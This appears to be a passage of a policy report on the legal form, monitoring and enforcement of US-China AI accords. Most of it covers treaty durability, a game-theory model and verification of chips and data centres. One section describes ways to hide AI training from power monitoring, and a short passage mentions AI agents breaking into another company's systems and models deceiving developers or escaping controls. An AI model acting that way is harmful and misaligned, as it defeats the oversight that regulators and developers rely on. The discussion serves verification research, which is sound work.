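*Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, by the legal scholar Nyarko (2019), is the largest study of the question. It covers 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. Nyarko tracked them through *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regular list of binding agreements, and counted an agreement as ended when it disappeared from the list.

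Many of the agreements were still in force when the data ended in 2012, so their full lifespans were unknown. Nyarko used survival analysis to include them, because leaving them out would have made agreements look too short-lived. An agreement made in 2005 and still listed in 2012 counts as having lasted at least seven years. The method combines these partial records with the completed ones to estimate an agreement's chance of lasting any given length of time.

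Senate treaties lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after Nyarko allowed for the subject, the partner country, the President in office and whether one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. In *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, the law professor Swaine loosely describes the advantage as "a few more years" on the books. That is much smaller than the gap between the famous cases above.

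The measure has two weaknesses. It treats all endings the same, whether the United States abandoned the agreement, the partner left, or both sides replaced it with something better. It also counts an agreement as lasting even if everyone ignores it. The Kellogg–Briand Pact, for example, counts as lasting because the State Department still lists it as in force. The study therefore measures formal endings well but hardly captures open breach or quiet neglect.

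Political scientist Barbara Koremenos raises a more damaging objection in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (2019). She points out that Nyarko did not account for how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Governments often choose a short term on purpose, and an agreement that expires on schedule has not failed. In a random sample of 234 agreements from around the world, 76 of which included the United States, she found that American executive agreements were far more likely than Senate treaties to deal with unpredictable conditions and to have an end date.

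Her best example is the 1962 coffee agreement, in which exporting and importing countries set export quotas to keep prices stable. Brazil wanted to lock in its large share, while African producers expected to grow. A fixed term let both sides sign, because they knew they could bargain again. The countries revised the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 to 30.8 per cent. The cooperation continued for about 25 years, though no single text lasted very long. The United States joined the 1962 agreement as a Senate treaty, so a treaty can also have a short term.

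Even if the difference in durability is real, the Senate vote may not cause it. Nyarko's working paper attributed the result to the "increased political costs" of getting the Senate's consent. The published summary reports only that treaties are more durable and that there are "qualitative differences" between the two forms. There are at least three possible explanations. The vote could make an agreement politically harder to leave, perhaps because senators who supported it would object. A President could choose the difficult route only for agreements he meant to keep, so that choosing it would signal his commitment to other countries. Or treaties could deal with subjects on which the countries involved, and both American political parties, already agree.

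The explanations lead to different advice. If the vote itself has an effect, sending an AI accord to the Senate would help it last. If Presidents mostly send agreements that already have wide support, a disputed AI accord would gain nothing from being sent and would probably fail. The latter explanation seems to fit the famous cases best, since the ABM and INF treaties had overwhelming support and the Iran deal never had a majority.

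There is also little evidence that foreign governments look for the signal. Swaine rechecked the cases that scholars usually cite. In one, Putin demanded a binding arms reduction agreement in 2002, but the insistence on a treaty came from American senators. Senators also forced the change of form for SALT II, the 1979 agreement limiting American and Soviet nuclear missiles and bombers. The Senate never voted on it, yet both governments stayed broadly within its limits until 1986, almost a year after it would have expired. Both preferred the limits to an open arms race, and they could count each other's launchers by satellite.

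Nyarko's list contains only binding agreements, so the study cannot show how long a non-binding accord is likely to last. Most AI accords are non-binding, including the US-China outcome of September 2026, and nobody has comparable figures for non-binding accords.

### Choosing a form for an AI accord

A Senate treaty would be the best choice for a promise that both American parties support and that other countries need to rely on for decades. It takes 67 votes if all senators are present, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so consent would show that both parties supported the accord. Molly Nixon (2026), in *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*, argues that persuading so many senators helps keep American commitments "limited and meaningful". The Senate could also make its consent conditional on a vote before any withdrawal, which Congress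 required by statute for NATO. A President might contest the condition, but a foreign partner would still be better off with it.

The main objection to seeking Senate consent is that it can take too long. Bradley and colleagues record that Biden sent the Senate only three treaties in his first two years. The Senate took 23 days to approve the one admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO. Another, the Kigali Amendment on gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners, spent ten months in the Senate and was approved almost six years after negotiations ended. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has been before the Senate since 1994. If the computing power used in the largest AI training runs quadrupled each year, it would grow about threefold during ten months in the Senate, and a limit that looked strict at the signing could be badly out of date by the vote.

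Negotiators can reduce this problem by keeping the numbers out of the main text. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, governments can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without ratifying them again. They need a new amendment only to add chemicals, such as the Kigali gases. An AI treaty could likewise combine a permanent duty to limit dangerous training with a schedule of thresholds that the parties update every year. Some senators would object that they were approving limits they had not seen.

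A statute can bind developers directly. It needs a majority in each house and the President's signature, although Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate, which is still easier than getting 67. A later President cannot repeal a statute alone. If the United States left an AI accord, the domestic duties would remain unless Congress had tied them to the accord. Congress could also let an agency update technical limits without a new vote.

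A statute cannot commit China or any other country, and American developers would complain that they faced limits their foreign rivals did not. Congress could respond by making the strictest duties depend on similar action abroad. A larger problem is that a President who dislikes a law can neglect it by leaving posts empty or rarely investigating anyone. The wording of a law also affects how easily a President can undo its policy. The Iran sanctions laws left the decisive choice to the President, so Trump could reverse American policy without asking Congress. A law that allowed the Commerce Department to limit training would be almost as easy to reverse, while one that required limits would give courts something to enforce. Majorities can also be slow to form, as with the frontier AI bills before Congress in December 2026.

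An executive accord can take effect the day it is signed, and the governments can change it as soon as they learn it is not working. This suits AI because nobody can predict with much confidence which abilities or training methods will be dangerous in three years. Koremenos's research suggests that short, renewable agreements are the right choice under that kind of uncertainty. A two-year accord that the parties renew and improve could do more than a permanent one with terms vague enough for everyone to accept.

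An executive accord may not outlast the President who made it, or even that President's interest in it. The US-China talks that began in Geneva in 2024 ended with the Biden administration. A partner that expects an accord to lapse will avoid giving up anything valuable early. An executive accord also cannot give the government new powers over developers. It works best when each side gets what it needs within a few months, as with the return of prisoners and withdrawal of troops under the 1973 Paris Peace Accords, or when both sides would want to keep the accord under almost any leader.

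Congress could combine the speed of an executive accord with some of the strength of a statute by authorising agreements in advance. It did this in 1954 with a surplus food law, under which presidents made many short agreements. Taiwan alone signed four by 1967, each with different quantities and products. A similar AI law could set duties for developers, let the President negotiate matching limits abroad for two or three years at a time, and require a vote before the United States left early. For agreements in general, Molly Nixon suggests a waiting period between Congress receiving the text and the agreement taking effect, as a further check. Even thirty days would give members a chance to object without much delay.

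An accord's form should also depend on how quickly its terms will go out of date. A commitment to keep people in control of nuclear weapons will mean much the same in twenty years, so it could reasonably wait for Senate consent. A cap on training runs would need revision almost every year. If a treaty fixed the cap, governments would either ignore it or be held to a limit that no longer made anyone safer.

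## How an accord can be monitored and enforced without a court

A yearly cap on training runs would accomplish little if either government could exceed it in secret. Senate consent would not prevent that, and international courts can seldom force a powerful country to keep its agreements, as the Medellín case showed. Governments nevertheless keep most of their agreements with one another, including many that are not legally binding.

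### Reciprocity, reputation and retaliation

*International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2010) describes three ways a government can lose by breaking an agreement. Its partner may stop complying too. Other governments may trust its promises less and ask for more in the next negotiation. Or the partner may retaliate, for example with sanctions, though this also does the partner some harm. None of these requires a binding text. Reciprocity alone kept the unratified SALT II limits in place for several years.

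Legal form affects how much a government has to lose by breaking an agreement. Lipson (1991) argued in *Why are some international agreements informal?* that a treaty publicly stakes a country's reputation, which makes its promise easier to believe. Leaders sometimes choose an informal agreement to avoid that exposure. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 with an exchange of letters and a private American assurance about removing missiles from Turkey. A treaty would have taken months and made the assurance public. But a government loses little reputation by breaking a promise that nobody else knows about, which was one weakness of Nixon's letters to Thieu.

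Guzman and Meyer give two further reasons for choosing a non-binding form. First, lost reputation and retaliation hurt the country that broke the agreement without giving its partner an equal gain. If some breaches are likely whatever the penalty, both sides may prefer the smaller penalty of a non-binding accord. Second, a non-binding accord makes it easier to break a rule, whether a country wants to cheat while its partner keeps complying or to move everyone to a better rule. That could suit AI, where technical limits go out of date quickly, but a partner may not be able to tell whether a government that exceeds an old cap is cheating or asking for a new one.

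Legal form also does not determine how closely the parties watch each other. *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) treats legal status, the depth of the obligations and monitoring arrangements as separate choices. The Kellogg–Briand Pact was binding but had no monitoring, while a non-binding AI accord could, in principle, have inspectors in every large data centre. *Information and International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2010), a study of nearly 200 treaties, notes that a lack of information about parties' performance is often a major barrier to cooperation.

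### How fast detection has to be

A simple game theory model shows why information matters. Suppose two governments decide each period whether to keep to a limit. Each gets a benefit of R per period while both comply. A government that breaches in secret gets a larger benefit, T, per period until its partner finds out k periods later. From then on both breach, and each gets P per period, which is less than R. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of benefit received a period from now. It is lower if leaders are impatient or doubt the accord will last.

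Complying forever is worth R/(1 − d). Breaching is worth T for the first k periods and P afterwards, which adds up to [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. The longer detection takes, the more the governments have to care about the future:

| Periods until detection (k) | Lowest d at which compliance holds |
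|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |
| 12 | 0.94 |

If two governments each have a discount factor of 0.6, complying is worth 7.5 to each. A breach that the partner discovers after one period is worth 6.5, so both comply. If discovery takes two periods, a breach is worth 8.9 and the accord fails, although neither government has changed its goals. A harsher penalty can compensate for slow detection. If P fell from 1 to −3, the threshold at two periods would return to 0.5, provided the threat was believable.

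The model assumes that a violator loses its advantage once its partner responds. If the breach instead gives it a lasting lead worth at least R per period, the right-hand side reaches 1 and no discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain the accord. This is the model's most serious problem for AI, because a country that secretly built a system able to speed up its own research might stay ahead for good. Its rivals would have to discover the project before it succeeded, since the threat of later punishment would not deter it.

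Real monitoring also produces false alarms, and in this model one mistake would end cooperation forever. Governments need a way to ask about suspicious evidence, and they need limited responses to small breaches. In March 1973, for example, the United States paused its troop withdrawal until North Vietnam released more prisoners. Finally, the model treats each country as a single decision-maker. A leader near the end of a term may care little about the next decade, and a developer may break a limit without its government knowing.

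### Three non-binding arrangements with a record

The Basel banking standards come from a committee of central banks and regulators that has met in Switzerland since the 1970s. In 1988 it published a rule that international banks should have capital, mostly shareholders' money, worth at least 8 per cent of their assets, weighted by risk. The committee has stated that its conclusions "do not, and were never intended to, have legal force" (quoted in Raustiala). Its member countries nevertheless put the standard into their domestic rules within about five years, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted it.

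Banks complied because their own regulators could penalise them. Governments imposed the rule partly because investors distrusted banks with little capital, and because a country that undercut the standard risked trouble for its banks in New York and London. National regulators already collected the banks' accounts, so they could check compliance without foreign inspectors. Since 2012 the committee has also published grades for its members' rules. In 2014 it rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", which embarrassed the EU but carried no penalty. The EU, Britain and the United States all missed the committee's January 2023 deadline for the last part of its reforms after the 2008 financial crisis. Countries have generally kept to the standards as a minimum, but less reliably where doing so would cost their own banks a lot.

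The Missile Technology Control Regime had a harder task, because its members wanted to restrain countries outside it. The G7 set it up in 1987 to limit exports of missiles and drones able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and it now has 35 members. It has no inspectors or penalties. Members apply a common list through their own export laws and tell one another when they refuse a licence, so that another supplier does not make the sale.

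Most of the retaliation came from the United States, which passed a law in 1990 requiring sanctions on foreign companies that sold restricted technology. In 1991 it penalised Chinese companies over missile sales to Pakistan, then lifted the sanctions in 1992 after China promised to follow the regime's guidelines. It imposed new ones in 1993 after concluding that the transfers had continued. Argentina gave up its Condor II missile under American pressure and joined the regime in 1993. North Korea stayed outside and sold missiles to several countries. The regime has slowed the spread of missiles by getting the best suppliers to refuse to sell, but it could do little about a determined supplier with nothing to gain from membership. After failing to persuade every member to relax the rules for large drones, the United States reinterpreted them for itself in 2020. This was the second kind of breach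 that Guzman and Meyer describe, an attempt to change the rule by departing from it.

The presidential nuclear initiatives of 1991 were the least formal of the three, with no signed agreement and no inspections. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them in January 1992.

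The United States finished withdrawing its weapons in 1992 and later destroyed the ground-launched warheads. Moscow brought its tactical warheads back to Russia from the other former Soviet republics by May 1992. American intelligence could observe ships and bases but could not count warheads in storage. US officials later said that Russia had not destroyed everything it promised to, but they had no inspection records to settle the matter. Both governments had wanted the withdrawals anyway, because they feared losing control of thousands of small weapons as the Soviet Union broke up. The initiatives got them to act within days but did much less to guarantee that stored warheads were destroyed.

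### Finding chips and data centres

Basel suggests that a non-binding AI standard could reach developers through national regulators that already have access to developers' records. But the United States and China would also want to check each other. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained.

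New chips are the easiest thing to track because only a few companies are involved in making them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced AI chips. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and three companies make the special memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre.

Chips already in use are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to a company. It has located the data centres for only 15 per cent, though it searched for large ones alone. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better than researchers who rely on public records.

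How much a hidden data centre matters depends on how long it would need to break the limit. The table's unit is the H100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, and the figures assume that the chips run at 40 per cent of their rated speed. The descriptions of what an observer could see draw on Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Size in H100 chips | Power | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to reach 10^27 operations |
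|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site, difficult to conceal | 7 hours | About 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers that satellites can usually pick out | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |

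A stricter cap is much harder to enforce. Only an enormous secret site could exceed 10^27 operations within a year, but a site that looked like a hospital could exceed 10^24 in a month. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a cap, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt threshold is thin. It comes from a single classifier trained on satellite images, which found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed the four smaller ones. The threshold also applies only if nobody is trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers could not rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

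Inspectors could also check electricity records. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) explores how far they could limit secret training by accounting for the power on a national grid. A steady 10-megawatt load would stand out, but a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine can produce one too. The method also leaves out power generated off the grid, which is a large omission because some of the biggest AI data centres run their own gas turbines.

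### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors who know where a data centre is must still find out whether it is training a model or only answering users' questions. During a large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate together and then exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a method to follow that rhythm even when it drifts (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

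On simulated data, their method caught at least 96 per cent of training runs at sites that claimed only to be running finished models, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needed only a meter that took two readings a second. They then tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and the only one that worked was varying the amount of work in each step enormously. This hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a full day. In small experiments, it also took roughly two to four times as much computing power to train an equally good model this way.

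If these results hold in real buildings, inspectors could discover illegal training at a registered site within days, and k in the model above would be very small. But an operator could try other tricks, such as training a model on a chip's spare capacity while the chip answers users. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines this trick and reports finding no earlier experiment that used measurements from outside the chip to check whether an operator was running only the work it had declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains that outside measurements are appealing because the operator under inspection controls the chip's internal counters. It calls it an open question whether power sensors are useful against a dishonest operator.

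Cloud companies could help monitor an accord by providing their billing records. To estimate how many operations a customer performed, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes multiplying the number of chips used by their top speed, the share of that speed they reached and the seconds they ran. A customer that used 1,000 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent of their rated speed would have performed about 10^24 operations. A customer could stay below the limit at each cloud company by splitting the work between several, so the companies would have to share their figures.

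Incidents are easier to check when they have an outside victim. Hugging Face could confirm that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems, whatever OpenAI reported. If a model deceives its developer or escapes its controls without leaving the company's network, foreign governments will probably learn of it only from the company, an auditor or a whistleblower.

Internal use is similarly hard to monitor. A power meter may show that a company is running a model, but not whether the model is writing emails or designing its successor. Algorithmic progress is even harder to monitor, because a better training method can fit in a short document. By one estimate, better methods cut the operations needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need 10^22 in a little over four years. Even an accord that everyone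 obeyed would lose its effect unless the parties kept lowering the cap, and each reduction would make violations harder to find.

### How ready the methods are

Physical inspections could begin before the more sophisticated tools are ready. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the best technical solutions were not yet feasible, but they thought access to data centres could often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, so that one layer can make up for another's weaknesses. It also considers specific problems, such as finding secret backdoors in large numbers of chips and protecting whistleblowers from their own governments.

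The experiments of late 2026 are encouraging but early, since the best results come from simulations. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by American, Chinese and other researchers, describes methods that rely on human oversight, technical proofs or infrastructure. It says that the methods vary in maturity and that the two countries need to develop them in a way both can trust. An American sensor in a Chinese data centre would look like a spying device unless Chinese engineers could take it apart, and the same is true of a Chinese sensor in an American data centre.

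In July 2026, leading figures from the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. For now, the US and China could probably verify a high cap on the largest training runs if each let inspectors into its registered sites. They could not verify a low cap or a ban on research with nearly as much confidence.

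### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

The most detailed proposal would impose both. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose researchers believe that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, in the international-law sense, to stop anyone from building such AI. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a global moratorium and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

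The 2025 draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a limit that some existing models exceeded. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would see the code and the data. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility. This rule is meant to make secret training too slow to be useful. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and about two years to reach 10^24. Governments would also have to prohibit research that made general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train.

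The draft puts these duties on governments, not directly on developers. Each government would have to stop companies in its territory from breaking the limits and, where necessary, change its laws to punish prohibited research. In the United States, such a change would take an act of Congress.

The United States and China would run the agreement through a two-member council, which other countries could later join. A technical body could change the caps immediately in an emergency, but each change would lapse after 30 days unless both countries approved it. This is a sensible way to keep the limits from going out of date. The rules on surprise inspections are weaker. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the council had agreed unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own sites. A similar unanimity rule worked poorly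 for the commission in Vietnam. The draft partly makes up for this by letting each country use its own satellites and spies and promising asylum to whistleblowers.

In response to a breach, the council could call for sanctions or demand that the violator give up its chips. Any member with credible evidence of a dangerous project could also act without the others' agreement. It would normally have to try measures such as sanctions first, but as a last resort it could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large groups of chips and could still be attacked afterwards.

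In the model, a penalty that severe would make P very low and deter almost any breach, if governments believed the threat. A threat to bomb a small country might be believable, but a threat to bomb China or the United States is much less so because both have nuclear weapons, and these are the countries most able to break the agreement. A false alarm could also start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that countries already take such action against weapons programmes they fear, and that clear rules would reduce misunderstandings. But their examples, Iraq and Iran, did not have nuclear weapons when they were attacked.

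They also answer the objection that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to readers who already expect superintelligence soon. On the research ban, they point out that probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier AI, so interviewing them and checking their employment might be practical. But they concede that a few researchers working on a new approach with ordinary computers could escape notice.

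Scher and colleagues acknowledged that governments lacked the political will for such an agreement and warned that delay would make it less effective. Their draft concentrates on training, so governments would need more intrusive controls over a model's use once it is dangerous simply to run. AI has advanced a great deal since they wrote, which strengthens their case for urgency but weakens their claim that the draft would be technically sufficient.

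### Narrower proposals

A bargain over the pace of development would be less ambitious. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to throttle China's AI development, presumably by restricting chips, and to use that threat to win a deal that slows both countries.

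In the model, if a slowdown keeps China behind, its benefit from complying might be 2 instead of 3, which would raise the one-period threshold from 0.5 to 0.75. If American restrictions would reduce China's payoff without a deal from 1 to −1, the threshold falls back to 0.5. But the same restrictions give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which foreign inspectors would find harder to track than TSMC's sales. The threat would also work only if Beijing believed that Washington would drop the restrictions after a deal, and Congress could keep some of them in place. Developers would have no duty to slow down until their governments imposed one.

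*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, makes a more modest proposal for a coordinating group with technical, industry and cybersecurity subgroups. The group would develop in phases and review incidents after they happened. It would not need a treaty, and it would give the incident channel announced in September 2026 people and procedures. Companies would take part without having to limit their models. The design adapts a 1998 arrangement under which the American and Chinese militaries discuss dangerous encounters at sea. China suspended those talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. An AI channel could also be suspended in a crisis, when both countries would need it.

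In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls another modest approach "AI safety in parallel". If each government acts at home and hopes the other will do the same, this approach resembles the 1991 nuclear initiatives. It would be quick to start, but neither side would have much reason to accept a burdensome limit if it could not check that the other was complying.

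Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route to their full agreement. The United States and China would start by promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on each other's power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. Later they would notify each other before large training runs and exchange confidential lists of their data centres every year. Asia Society similarly expects a set of technical and political channels over the next year or two, not a single arms-control treaty. It expects these to begin with risks both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology.

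Advance notice of training runs looks like the best early test of an accord. Each government could check the other's notices against satellite images and power records. A missing notice would be a small breach, and the other government could respond in proportion, for example by withholding its own next notice. The US government could require developers to provide the information for its notices under the Defense Production Act, as Biden's 2023 executive order did.
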